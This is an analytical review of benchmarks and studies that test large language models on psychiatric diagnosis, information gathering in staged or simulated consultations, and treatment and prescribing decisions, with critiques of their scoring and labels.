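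GPT-5-mini scored 71.0% on the charts and 88.5% on the narratives, which is strange because the charts contain more of the information needed for a diagnosis. Something other than diagnostic ability may have lowered its chart score, so its raw answers would be worth checking. The narratives both leave out symptoms and replace clinical terms with a patient's own words, so the comparison can't show which change makes diagnosis harder. A third set, with complete information in everyday language, would separate the two effects.

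### Giving models the experts' rules

MentalBench does not give the model diagnostic criteria. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) gave the model criteria in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, using vignettes from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases* and decision trees from a handbook of differential diagnosis. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that leads to a diagnosis or rules one out.

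*AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 93 vignettes. In the basic condition, the model read the vignette and listed its diagnoses. In the other, it answered yes-or-no questions from a decision tree one at a time, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and its answers determined the diagnosis.

Sarma and colleagues measured sensitivity (recall) and positive predictive value (precision). With the basic prompt, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 76.7% and a positive predictive value of 40.4%. With the trees, its sensitivity fell to 70.9% and its positive predictive value rose to 65.3%. For every 100 disorders in the answer key, GPT-4o found about 77 and added about 113 wrong ones with the basic prompt, compared with about 71 found and 38 wrong ones added with the trees.

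The trees removed about two-thirds of the wrong diagnoses, along with a few of the right ones. The fall in GPT-4o's sensitivity wasn't statistically significant, but the fall was significant in four of the team's six comparisons. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the use. A missed disorder may be worse than an extra one when a tool suggests possibilities to a psychiatrist, but 113 wrong diagnoses to 77 right ones is clearly a bad result for a person diagnosing themselves at home.

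A decision tree supplies facts, but it also makes the model check one criterion at a time, in a sensible order, and prevents it from listing a disorder whose exclusions it hasn't checked. Any of these could have reduced overdiagnosis, so the improvement doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4o lacked the experts' knowledge. The models did have some gaps in knowledge or vocabulary. Dolan reports that they misread terms such as "ego-dystonic" (describing thoughts that feel foreign to the person who has them), and that the team reworded questions on a training set of vignettes until the models interpreted them correctly.

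### Rechecking without any rules

A follow-up study comes closer to separating knowledge from procedure. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, gave four models 106 vignettes from the same book. After a model listed its diagnoses, the team showed them to it in pairs and asked whether both were necessary or one explained the other better. The prompt contained no criteria, and the procedure could only remove diagnoses.

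The answer key contains 163 diagnoses. The table counts the models' correct and wrong ones before and after the recheck:

| Model | Correct, before | Wrong, before | Correct, after | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 124 | 133 | 121 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 125 | 108 | 120 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 127 | 86 | 121 | 67 |
| o3-pro | 135 | 48 | 126 | 40 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 removed 98 diagnoses between them, and 90 of those were wrong. Only about half of their original diagnoses were wrong, so they can't have been deleting at random. They already had the knowledge to reject many of these diagnoses but hadn't used it the first time. This is stronger evidence than the MentalBench experiment, because the counts are published and the models weren't told how many diagnoses should remain.

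The recheck prompt as printed has no place for the vignette, and the team sent each prompt without earlier messages. They presumably added the vignette, since the prompt refers to "this patient". If they didn't, the models were judging from the names of the disorders alone, and the result would mainly show that the models know which disorders tend to exclude each other.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro reason before they answer, and they made fewer wrong diagnoses in their initial answers. This suggests that answering too quickly is part of the problem, though o3-pro differs from GPT-4.1 in other ways that could also explain the improvement. Rechecking did little for o3-pro, removing eight wrong diagnoses and nine correct ones. Sarma and colleagues name o3-pro with rechecking as the best combination, but by these counts its F1 was slightly higher without rechecking (0.78 versus 0.77).

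### What else could explain the errors

These experiments are evidence of a gap between knowing psychiatric facts and applying them to a case, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. Models often gave diagnoses that they could reject when asked a narrower question. However, an inability to reason is only one possible explanation for why they didn't reject those diagnoses the first time.

The prompt may have caused some of the extra diagnoses. In their follow-up study, Sarma and colleagues told the models that the patient had "one or more" diagnoses and illustrated the answer format with two, although 62 of the 106 vignettes had only one. Every model diagnosed a disorder in the one vignette that had none, but the prompt had ruled out the correct answer. However, they also told the models to leave out incorrect and merely possible diagnoses, and GPT-4.1 still gave 2.2 per vignette, compared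 with the book's 1.5.

Some of the extra diagnoses may also be defensible. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians who saw the same patient often disagreed about diagnoses such as major depression, and the casebook gives only its authors' diagnoses. If other psychiatrists diagnosed the same vignettes, researchers could count how many of a model's "wrong" diagnoses some of those psychiatrists also made.

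MentalBench allowed only letters as answers, so models without hidden reasoning could not work through the criteria, which may partly explain the results. Since reasoning models overdiagnosed less in the follow-up study, the MentalBench cases are worth rerunning on current models with and without thinking mode.

Sun and colleagues asked for exactly one diagnosis per patient in MentalDx Bench, so models didn't have to decide how many to give, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still chose the wrong disorder for 40% of the patients. It had to pick from 76 disorders and find the relevant details in a clinician's notes, whereas MentalBench gives it a short text built around the deciding detail and two serious candidates. A model can succeed on MentalBench and fail on MentalDx Bench because it overlooked a symptom, didn't think of the right disorder, or never learned the rule that separates two rare ones.

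Pairing recall tasks with cases would distinguish these explanations. For each record that a model gets wrong, the tester could ask it for the deciding rule in one fresh conversation and ask whether the record contains the deciding symptom in another. If the model gets both right, it has what it needs for the diagnosis, so its error must lie in combining the two. If it gets the rule wrong, it may lack the knowledge, which a better textbook in the prompt could supply.

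## Testing diagnosis when information arrives in stages

A psychiatrist who meets a depressed patient for the first time has to decide what to ask and when the answers justify a diagnosis. A test that gives the model a complete case removes both decisions. In a consultation, a model that settled on major depression after the first few answers could miss an earlier manic episode.

Some researchers divide a written record into parts and reveal them in order, to see when the model commits to a diagnosis. Others let the model interview a simulated patient, played by another language model, to see what information it gathers.

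### How Safe-Psych works

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Ask Before You Diagnose*. Their benchmark, Safe-Psych, appeared that July and contains 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five parts in a fixed order: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, the psychiatrist's examination, a psychologist's tests, and other relevant diagnoses such as epilepsy.

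Two psychiatrists independently read each whole note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis. If it did, they gave the diagnosis and marked the earliest part by which there was enough information to make it. A third psychiatrist settled disagreements about the diagnosis and about whether the information was sufficient. These labels determine the correct action at each stage. The model should clarify (ask for specific further information) before the marked part and diagnose from that part on. If the note never contains enough information, the model should keep clarifying until the last part and then abstain, an option that MentalBench's ambiguous cases did not offer.

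An invented case shows how this works:

| Part | What the note adds | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Presenting symptoms | A woman in her forties is low, can't sleep and hears voices calling her worthless | Clarify |
| 2. Psychiatric history | No earlier admissions | Clarify |
| 3. Psychiatric examination | Deep depression for two months; the voices began in the second month; no past elation, drug use or heavy drinking | Diagnose a severe depressive episode with psychotic symptoms |
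| 4. Psychological tests | A score in the severe range on a depression scale | Diagnose |
| 5. Other diagnoses | Nothing relevant | Diagnose |

A model that answers "schizophrenia" after part 1 has diagnosed prematurely, and the case ends there. The answer would be premature even if it named the right disorder. A model that asks whether the voices or the low mood came first receives part 2, asks again, receives part 3 and diagnoses on time. If it is still asking for information after part 5, the request counts as abstaining, and the model has missed a diagnosis that the experts could make.

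Now suppose the examination doesn't record when the voices began, and part 5 mentions epilepsy but not the date of the last seizure. Seizures can cause hallucinations, so the psychiatrists might judge this note insufficient. In that case, the model should clarify four times and then abstain.

Safe-Psych provides the next part of the case whatever the model asks for, so it tests whether a model asks for more information but not whether its questions are good.

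### Diagnosing too early or not at all

In one experiment, the models read the whole note at once, with instructions to abstain if the evidence was insufficient or fitted several diagnoses. Most of them still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the experts had judged insufficient. Presacan and colleagues ran four models five times each:

| Model | Diagnosed, insufficient notes | Abstained, insufficient notes | Abstained, sufficient notes |
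|---|---|---|---|
| Med42 8B | 92% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 31% | 21% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24% | 76% | 58% |

A model that detects missing information should abstain far more often on insufficient notes than on sufficient ones. The gap between the two rates was 18 percentage points for Mistral, about 15 for GPT-5.4 and only 4 for Med42, a medical model. Mistral made the fewest unsafe diagnoses, mainly because it abstained so often. Because insufficient notes were rare, fewer than one in five of GPT-5.4's abstentions were on notes that the experts considered insufficient.

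When the notes arrived in stages, the plain prompt asked for a diagnosis and its ICD-10 code, and mentioned that more information might follow. Presacan and colleagues looked at the first stage of cases in which the experts would have asked for clarification. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for specific information in over half of them, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than 10%. These rates partly reflect how closely each model followed the prompt, which had asked for a diagnosis at that stage.

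The scoring also counts even a tentative answer such as "Provisional diagnosis: depressive episode, further evaluation needed" as a diagnosis, because the model has named an answer and hasn't asked for anything specific. A doctor could write the same line on admission while still considering other diagnoses.

A more cautious prompt instructed the models to diagnose only when they had enough evidence and otherwise to ask for what was missing. They made far fewer premature diagnoses and more on-time ones, but in many cases they never reached a diagnosis. The prompt seems to have made them more reluctant to diagnose in general, but not much better at recognising which notes were incomplete.

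Extra reasoning didn't clearly help. Under the cautious prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 23 of the 95 insufficient cases (24.2%) with thinking switched off, 18 (18.9%) with a small thinking allowance and 22 (23.2%) with a larger one. These differences could easily be due to chance. With the larger allowance, it also abstained on 71% of the sufficient cases.

### How far to trust the labels and the judge

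The two psychiatrists gave the same full ICD-10 code in 79.9% of the cases that both considered sufficient for a diagnosis, and a code from the same broad group in 89.5%. When GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis after reading the whole note, it matched the reference's full code 41% of the time and its broad group 86% of the time. It usually recognised the kind of illness but was much less reliable than a psychiatrist about the exact diagnosis.

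Agreement was high for depression (92% for a moderate episode of recurrent depressive disorder) but only 37% for unspecified acute psychosis. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed poorly on depression, but they interviewed patients separately, while the Romanian psychiatrists read the same notes, which often included depression scores.

The psychiatrists agreed 90.4% of the time on whether a note was sufficient, but kappa was only 0.59 because most notes were sufficient. They disagreed on about 100 notes, slightly more than the 95 that count as insufficient in the results. Nearly all the disputed notes must have been counted as sufficient or dropped from the analysis. If they were counted as sufficient, a model that abstained on one was marked wrong even though one of the two psychiatrists had also judged the note insufficient. Separate results for the disputed notes would show how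 often this happened.

The team took the longest notes from about 6,000 candidates, which helps explain why only 9% were insufficient. It had already excluded patients whose admission and discharge diagnoses were inconsistent. Some of those patients' first diagnoses were presumably wrong, so Safe-Psych may understate the harm of committing to a diagnosis early. The psychiatrists had also read the whole note before they marked the earliest sufficient part, and a diagnosis can look obvious sooner in hindsight, which makes the timing labels lenient towards models.

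The study also has more common limits. All the notes come from one hospital, 77% of the patients are women, and a language model translated the text from Romanian, which may have changed how certain some statements sound. Anonymisation removed exact dates, patients' own words and most of the psychiatric history, so some notes may be insufficient only because of these deletions.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. It recorded whether each response committed to a diagnosis and whether it asked for specific information, and fixed rules turned those two findings into an action. To check the judge, three of the paper's authors labelled 149 responses, chosen to include many borderline ones. The judge's macro-F1 against their majority vote was 0.84. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.89 among the three people and 0.86 with the judge added as a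 fourth. Half of the rater pairs in the second figure consist of two people, so the judge's own agreement with them was closer to 0.83. This agreement is high enough to support the large differences between models, but not the small ones.

### DIPSY: asking for every fact

*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the questions themselves. It took 115 symptom profiles from MentalBench, five for each of 23 disorders, and turned each into three patients with different backgrounds, for a total of 345 patients. Every profile meets the full criteria for one disorder. A language model described each symptom in advance in a sentence of everyday language.

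The tested model opens with "What brings you in today?" and the patient mentions one symptom. At each turn, the model lists possible diagnoses and asks a question. The simulator picks the one item in the patient's profile that the question is about, then writes the reply in a second step, using only that item. If nothing matches, the patient replies that they are unsure or haven't noticed any such problem. The model can stop at any turn, up to a limit of 20. Because the patient volunteers almost nothing after the opening complaint, testers can trace each fact to the question that produced it.

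Shin and colleagues ran all the interviews twice, once with GPT-5.6 Terra as both patient and judge and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles. The question score, shown here for the first set, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model asks about unresolved symptoms that bear on the diagnoses it is considering.

| Model | Correct, GPT patient | Correct, Gemini patient | Turns, GPT patient | Turns, Gemini patient | Question score |
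|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 77.4% | 8.4 | 6.9 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 69.6% | 15.1 | 10.6 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 73.6% | 7.3 | 6.2 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 50.9% | 11.5 | 10.4 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.5% | 45.8% | 19.4 | 18.9 | 0.24 |

With 345 patients, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points, so the first three models are hard to rank by accuracy. With the GPT patient, GPT-5.4 took twice as many turns as Gemini 3.8 Flash to reach about the same accuracy. But GPT-5.4's interviews were 30% shorter with the Gemini patient, so how a model interviews depends partly on which model plays the patient.

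In one interview, Qwen3 235B collected plenty of evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong. The patient had bipolar II disorder, but by the seventh turn Qwen was considering only major depression. Two turns later the patient described taking on extra work and messaging people with ideas, which suggests hypomania, but Qwen kept asking about depression and diagnosed it. Qwen still got the maximum score of 1.00 for sufficient evidence. That score measures how fully the model has covered the criteria for the disorder it chose, so a model can get the maximum by looking only for evidence that confirms its diagnosis. Across all the interviews with the GPT patient, Qwen gave wrong but well-supported diagnoses in 19% and Llama in 30%.

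The score for the list of possible diagnoses is also flawed, because the reference list always includes the patient's true disorder, even before anything the patient has said points to it. A model can therefore lose marks for leaving out a disorder it has no evidence for yet. Two psychiatrists rated the lists and questions from 46 interviews, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.43 for lists and 0.46 for questions. The automatic scores partly match the psychiatrists' judgment, but they are too rough to rank models that score close together.

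DIPSY also has no condition in which the model reads the whole profile, so its accuracy figures don't show whether a model asked poor questions or drew poor conclusions from the answers. MentalBench offers a partial comparison, because its complete charts come from the same 115 profiles. Qwen3 235B diagnosed 85% of those charts correctly but only 46% to 51% of DIPSY's patients. Some of that gap must come from the format, since MentalBench supplies four options and DIPSY requires the model to name the disorder unaided.

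### Live consultations and static records

LingxiDiagBench does test the same models both ways, on finished consultations and on live ones. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of running the live consultation, from leaving the model to its own devices to giving it a five-phase clinical guide and looking up diagnostic guidelines as it went. These are the results on synthetic patients, as percentages correct:

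| Model | Four options: static | Four options: live, unguided | Four options: live, guide and look-up | First of twelve-group codes: static | First code: live, unguided | First code: live, guide and look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.0 | 34.0 | 43.0 | 46.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 35.5 | 47.8 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.1 | 35.5 | 34.5 | 43.8 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
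| GPT-5 Mini | 43.4 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 48.7 | 26.5 | 31.0 |

Unguided live consultations lowered these models' scores by 9 to 17 points on the four options and by 14 to 23 on the first code. The guide and look-up usually recovered some of the loss. Scores did not clearly drop on the easiest task, telling depression from anxiety. The best live score, DeepSeek-V3.2's 92.3%, seems to be 48 of 52 patients, judging by the steps between the published percentages, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 97%.

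Poor information gathering, which Xu and colleagues blame for the drop, can't fully explain it. The static consultations were also conducted by a language model, Qwen3 32B, following the same five-phase guide, and then polished. Qwen3 32B got 43.8% right on the four options when it read those transcripts, but only 31.5% when it followed the guide in live consultations. The polishing, the patients or some other difference in the set-up must therefore matter too. The live test appears to use only 200 patients. Most live scores on the first code are below the 35% that always answering "depressive episode" would get on the full set, which suggests that the 200 may be a different mix.

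A cleaner comparison uses the Shanghai hospital's patients. The static consultations were their conversations with real psychiatrists, while in the live version a language model played the patients from their records. When five models interviewed these simulated patients without guidance, their accuracy on the four options fell by 6 to 10 points. On the first code, the change ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 12. So interviewing seems to lower accuracy, though less than the synthetic results suggest.

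A well-conducted consultation didn't guarantee an accurate diagnosis. GPT-4o rated the quality of each live consultation, and its ratings correlated moderately with diagnostic accuracy (0.43). With the five-phase guide but no look-up, Kimi K2 Thinking had one of the best-rated consultation styles but the lowest overall diagnostic score of thirteen models.

### Simulated oral examinations

A similar gap appears in general medicine. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) converted 990 published case reports into oral examinations. The model questions and examines the patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, ranked the right diagnosis first in 35% of cases, compared with 69% when it received all the information at once.

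The scoring makes that gap look wider than it is. In the interactive version, a correct diagnosis counted only if the model had also ordered at least one relevant test. The full-information version had no such rule. When closely related diagnoses also counted as correct, but the rule about tests still applied, Gemini scored 75% in the interactive version and 93% in the full-information version.

Still, the models stopped early. Gemini averaged 4.4 requests for history or examination findings and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0, although the limit was 15. A language model sorted 738 failures by cause and attributed 291 to settling on a diagnosis too soon, 348 to poor initial hypotheses, and only 90 to inadequate tests.

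Chiu and colleagues grouped psychiatry with neurology, 136 cases in all, and found that most models were comparatively weak in that group and in paediatrics. They give no separate result for psychiatry, so their study doesn't show that models do worst in psychiatry, although Presacan and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. The rule about tests may also have lowered performance on psychiatric cases more than on others, because few psychiatric diagnoses have a test that supports them.

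### What simulated patients can't show

Simulated patients are usually more cooperative than real ones. A DIPSY patient who has had a hypomanic episode will describe it when the model asks the right question. A real patient may remember such an episode as the best month of their life and deny that anything was wrong. None of these tests lets the model check with a relative during the interview, or see and hear the patient. A model that does well with simulated patients may therefore do worse in a clinic.

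The simulation can also penalize a model unfairly. DIPSY's patient answers about only one item even if the question covers two, and an imperfect match between the question and the patient's profile can hide a symptom the model asked about.

High realism ratings are limited evidence that simulated patients behave like real ones. Three clinical psychologists gave DIPSY's patients average scores above 4.6 out of 5, but they rated only 46 conversations, none of them with the two weakest interviewers. Xu and colleagues found that language models playing patients tended to talk too much, reveal all their symptoms at once and sound too polished. After they rewrote the prompts to correct this, their best simulated patient scored 4.67 out of 5, higher than the 4.30 given to transcripts of real patients. Since a simulated patient can't be more realistic than a real one, the scale must partly measure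 how well a patient matches the judges' expectations.

Every DIPSY patient also has exactly one disorder, and the model has to name one at the end, so abstaining is never right. Safe-Psych includes abstaining but doesn't assess the model's questions. A better test would cover both by adding patients whose history can't support a diagnosis, however good the questions are. It could also have every model diagnose from the other models' interviews and from a psychiatrist's interview with the same patient. If a model does well with the psychiatrist's transcript but badly with its own, its questions are the problem, whereas if it does badly with both, better questions alone won't fix its diagnoses.

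## Testing treatment, management and follow-up

Even after a correct diagnosis of bipolar I disorder, there are several ways to treat the depressed man who once had ten days of mania. Quetiapine, lurasidone and lithium are all reasonable first drugs, and the choice depends on his kidney function, his weight, what he has tried before and what he is willing to take. Sertraline alone would be a mistake. A test with a single reference answer would mark most of the good choices wrong, but accepting any drug for depression would mean accepting sertraline alone.

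Professionals don't agree on treatment either. *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health* compares the advice that GPs, psychiatrists, psychologists and four chatbots gave on the same depression vignette. Of the GPs, 86% recommended a counsellor, compared with 49% of the psychiatrists and 53% of the psychologists. Three of the chatbots recommended one every time. An answer that recommends every option will match most reference answers, even though a patient couldn't follow all of that advice at once.

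Psychiatrists may choose different drugs even when they agree on the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues print six psychiatrists' answers for a 58-year-old man with psychotic depression. Five of the six gave the same diagnosis, but between them they chose five different drugs. A specialist's accuracy ratings for these choices ranged from 2 to 5 out of 5.

Reference answers also go out of date. In one of PsychiatryBench's printed cases, a man dreads public speaking, and the reference answer, from a 2009 textbook, suggests "an antidepressant such as imipramine". Doctors now usually start with a newer type of antidepressant, an SSRI such as sertraline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an SSRI, and the model judge still gave it 95. A program that compared drug names would have marked the answer wrong. Guidelines also differ between countries, so a reference answer should include a date and a country.

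Finally, one unsafe choice can outweigh many good ones, as with the man who started sertraline too soon after phenelzine.

### Choosing, planning and revising

Choosing a treatment can be a single decision, but a management plan requires putting several steps in order. Revising treatment means deciding whether new information should change a plan already under way.

Similarity scores can miss a mistake in the order of treatment. In another of PsychiatryBench's printed cases, a woman has a dental abscess but is too frightened of dentists to have it treated. The textbook recommends treating the abscess first, under sedation or general anaesthetic if necessary, and then offering therapy for the phobia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended antibiotics and painkillers to allow time for therapy "before definitive dental treatment becomes necessary". The judge gave this answer 90, as the two plans contain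 nearly the same elements. But the order matters because the woman is in pain from a potentially serious infection, and gradual exposure to dentists takes time.

For an example of revision, suppose the man with bipolar disorder starts lithium:

| Visit | New information | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Normal kidney and thyroid tests | Start lithium and arrange blood tests |
| Week 4 | Mood slightly better; fine tremor in the hands; lithium level 0.7 mmol/L | Continue, since a fine tremor is common at a safe level |
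| Week 12 | Mood good; daily ibuprofen for back pain for two weeks; diarrhoea, coarse tremor and unsteady walking; lithium level 1.8 mmol/L; worse kidney function | Stop lithium and ibuprofen and send him to hospital the same day |
| Week 14 | No symptoms; normal kidney function | Either restart lithium with close monitoring or change the drug, and find another painkiller |

Ibuprofen makes the kidneys clear less lithium, so the lithium level can become toxic even though the dose hasn't changed. The man feels better than he has for months, so his mood doesn't indicate a problem. A model that sees a successful treatment and a tremor might continue the lithium and add propranolol. That would be reasonable at week 4 if the tremor bothered him, but dangerous at week 12.

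The test also needs a version in which he takes no ibuprofen and at week 12 has only the same fine tremor and a lithium level of 0.7. The right decision is then to change nothing. A model that stops lithium in both versions is reacting to any mention of a side effect, and it would put the man at needless risk of relapse.

### What PsychiatryBench's follow-up tasks test

PsychiatryBench's follow-up task gives a model the patient's history, any follow-up reports and the question in a single prompt, so the model never has to revise its own plan. In the lithium example, the toxic level would appear just above the question, before the model had given any answer. Fouda and colleagues call the task "multi-turn" in their abstract, but each item consists of one prompt and one answer. Only six of the 27 items include a second follow-up.

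The sequential task doesn't follow a patient through time either, although Fouda and colleagues define sequential reasoning as tracking information "across multiple time points". Each vignette comes with six questions about the differential diagnosis, the evidence for it, causes, treatment, prognosis and classification. The model receives all six together, and the vignette doesn't change to show the patient starting a drug, getting worse or coming back.

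The sequential prompt also includes part of the answer. Its instructions for treatment are to cover location, physical treatments, psychological support and social considerations, which are the headings of the textbook's answer in the printed case. This may help explain why GPT-oss came last of the fifteen models on treatment, management and follow-up but fifth on sequential questions.

The table shows eight of the models, with their scores for definitions as a comparison. The same model judge scored all five tasks.

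| Model | Treatment | Management | Follow-up | Sequential | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking mode | 88.4 | 88.6 | 90.4 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 88.0 | 87.9 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 96.9 | 87.0 |
| MedGemma | 84.2 | 81.7 | 79.2 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 78.7 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
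| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.4 | 78.7 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 82.7 |
| GPT-oss | 67.8 | 72.2 | 64.5 | 93.4 | 86.3 |
| Average of all fifteen | 81.9 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 90.6 | 86.1 |

The scores only partly support the abstract's claim of "substantial gaps in clinical consistency and safety", particularly in follow-up and management. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did about as well on follow-up as on definitions, and slightly better on follow-up than on treatment. Weaker models did worse on follow-up than on definitions, by 22 points for GPT-oss and 16 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

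Follow-up separates the models more than any other task the judge scored, with 26 points between the best and the worst. Without GPT-oss and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the range shrinks to 15 points, and even that is uncertain because the task has only 27 items. Management doesn't stand out, since its average is slightly higher than that for treatment and its range of 16 points is narrower than the 19 for free-text diagnosis. In their results section, Fouda and colleagues name other tasks, classifying specific disorders and extended matching items, as the persistent challenges.

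The claim about safety has even less support, because none of these scores measures safety directly. Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test behaviour such as recognising acute suicide risk. The follow-up prompt has the judge give credit for understanding the case as well as for the new plan. An answer that described the man's bipolar disorder accurately but recommended continuing his lithium at week 12 could therefore still earn some points.

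### PsychBench and the discharge prescription

Wang and colleagues tested prescribing on the 300 hospital patients in PsychBench. The model reads the patient's history and the first examinations and test results after admission, then ranks its recommendations from a list of 34 drugs. The reference answer is the set of drugs the patient was taking at discharge.

Suppose a patient goes home on olanzapine, sertraline and lorazepam, in that order of importance, and the model recommends quetiapine followed by sertraline. Its first choice is wrong. Half of its recommendations match the prescription, and it has named one of the patient's three drugs. PsychBench has a separate score for each of these:

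| Score | What it measures | Average of 16 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Choice Alignment Score | How often the model's first drug matches the first drug in the reference | 10.6% | 15.7% (Hunyuan-lite) |
| Medication Match Score | The share of the model's drugs that are in the reference | 33.3% | 37.7% (Hunyuan-pro) |
| Recommendation Coverage Rate | The share of the reference drugs that the model names | 36.3% | 43.7% (Moonshot-v1-32k) |

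Some of the 89% of first choices marked wrong may have suited the patient. In the example, quetiapine gets no credit, although it is an antipsychotic like olanzapine and might have worked equally well. Wang and colleagues accept that the discharge prescription is not the only correct answer.

The model's information also comes from around the time of admission, while the reference may reflect weeks of trying and adjusting drugs, so even an excellent psychiatrist couldn't always predict it. Hunyuan-lite scored best on matching the first drug and worst on principal diagnosis, which suggests that this match is a poor measure of clinical skill. It matched the first drug for 47 patients and GPT-4 did so for 39, so the difference could easily be chance.

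Psychiatrists recommended drugs for 100 of the same patients, but the paper reports only specialists' ratings of those recommendations. Calculating the three match scores for the psychiatrists too would show how much of the models' shortfall comes from the test.

In 33% of the errors analysed, the prescribing recommendation conflicted with the patient's current condition, often because the model suggested antidepressants for someone with marked manic or psychotic symptoms. Another 24% involved overtreatment, 18% too little caution about side effects, and 14% a failure to consider earlier treatment. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a model's advice was dangerous.

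Asking the models to reason step by step made their recommendations match the psychiatrists' prescriptions less often. The average Medication Match Score fell from 35.3% to 28.5%, and coverage from 38.1% to 33.6%. Wang and colleagues found that the models summarised past treatment accurately but then tended to recommend drugs from the record, even ones they had just described as ineffective. The psychiatrists' prescriptions overlapped less with earlier treatment.

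This is the most direct evidence here that a model can have a fact about a patient and not use it. But returning to an earlier drug can be right if the dose was too low or the patient stopped too soon, and the paper doesn't report how many of these repeats were mistakes. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may do better, so the experiment is worth repeating.

### Finding facts in a long record

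PsychBench's task on "long-term course management" tests reading comprehension more than management. The model receives the dated notes from a patient's hospital stay and answers three open questions and four multiple-choice questions about them. One question asks how the patient's mental state changed after the first session of electroconvulsive therapy, and another asks which blood test result has newly risen above the normal range.

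The models answered 82.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on average, and more than half scored above 85%. Questions about changes over time accounted for 42% of errors, questions that required a summary for 39%, and questions that required finding a single fact for 5%. Some of this difference may be due to how many questions of each type the test contained.

Models that accept long texts were also often less accurate when the answer lay between about 20% and 40% of the way through the record. In a real file, the note about ibuprofen could easily be in that part. A model that misses it may still identify the high lithium level but not the cause, and the man's level could rise again after he restarts lithium.

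The task requires finding the note but not deciding what the doctor should do next. The records also cover a single hospital stay, whereas much psychiatric treatment consists of outpatient visits over months or years. There appears to be no published psychiatric test that follows patients through several such visits and scores the treatment decision at each one.

### Psychiatrists working with GPT-4

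Wang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 helped psychiatrists. Sixty psychiatrists, twenty at each of three levels of experience, worked on diagnosis, differential diagnosis and medication with and without GPT-4's answers. One specialist scored the results on seven five-point scales, for a maximum of 35, and another reviewed the scores.

| Experience | Score alone | Score with GPT-4 | Minutes per case alone | Minutes per case with GPT-4 |
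|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 22.9 | 26.3 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 to 10 years | 26.4 | 27.9 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Over 10 years | 29.0 | 30.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 |

Only the least experienced group's score improved significantly. With GPT-4, these psychiatrists did about as well as the middle group alone. Their medication accuracy ratings rose by 14%, but GPT-4 had almost no effect on how well prescriptions followed guidelines at any level of experience. The least experienced group also seemed better at avoiding contraindicated drugs, though this could have been chance.

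The study's design may exaggerate the benefit of GPT-4's help. Each psychiatrist worked both with and without it, and in the assisted condition they "modified their answers" after reading GPT-4's, so they seem to have seen the same cases twice. If so, some of the improvement came from a second look, and much of the time saved came from already knowing the case. A comparison group that revised its answers without GPT-4 would separate these effects from GPT-4's contribution.

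In the study, GPT-4 named the first discharge drug for only 13% of patients, but its answers may still have helped junior doctors prescribe better, which the match scores don't measure. A psychiatrist can use a good summary of past treatment even if they reject the drug it recommends.

### Other ways to mark a prescription

The earliest results on treatment were very positive. Lokadjaja and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3.5 did exceptionally well on 100 psychiatric vignettes, especially on management strategies and diagnosis. These results are hard to compare with PsychBench's because a general strategy is much easier to get right than a particular patient's discharge medication.

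Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, used a method that falls between the two. They wrote 50 sets of vignettes about bipolar depression and asked experts to name the five best next drug treatments for each, and five that were poor or contraindicated. Several answers can count as correct, and testers can report harmful choices separately. The method suits a single decision about medication, but testers have to update the lists as evidence changes.

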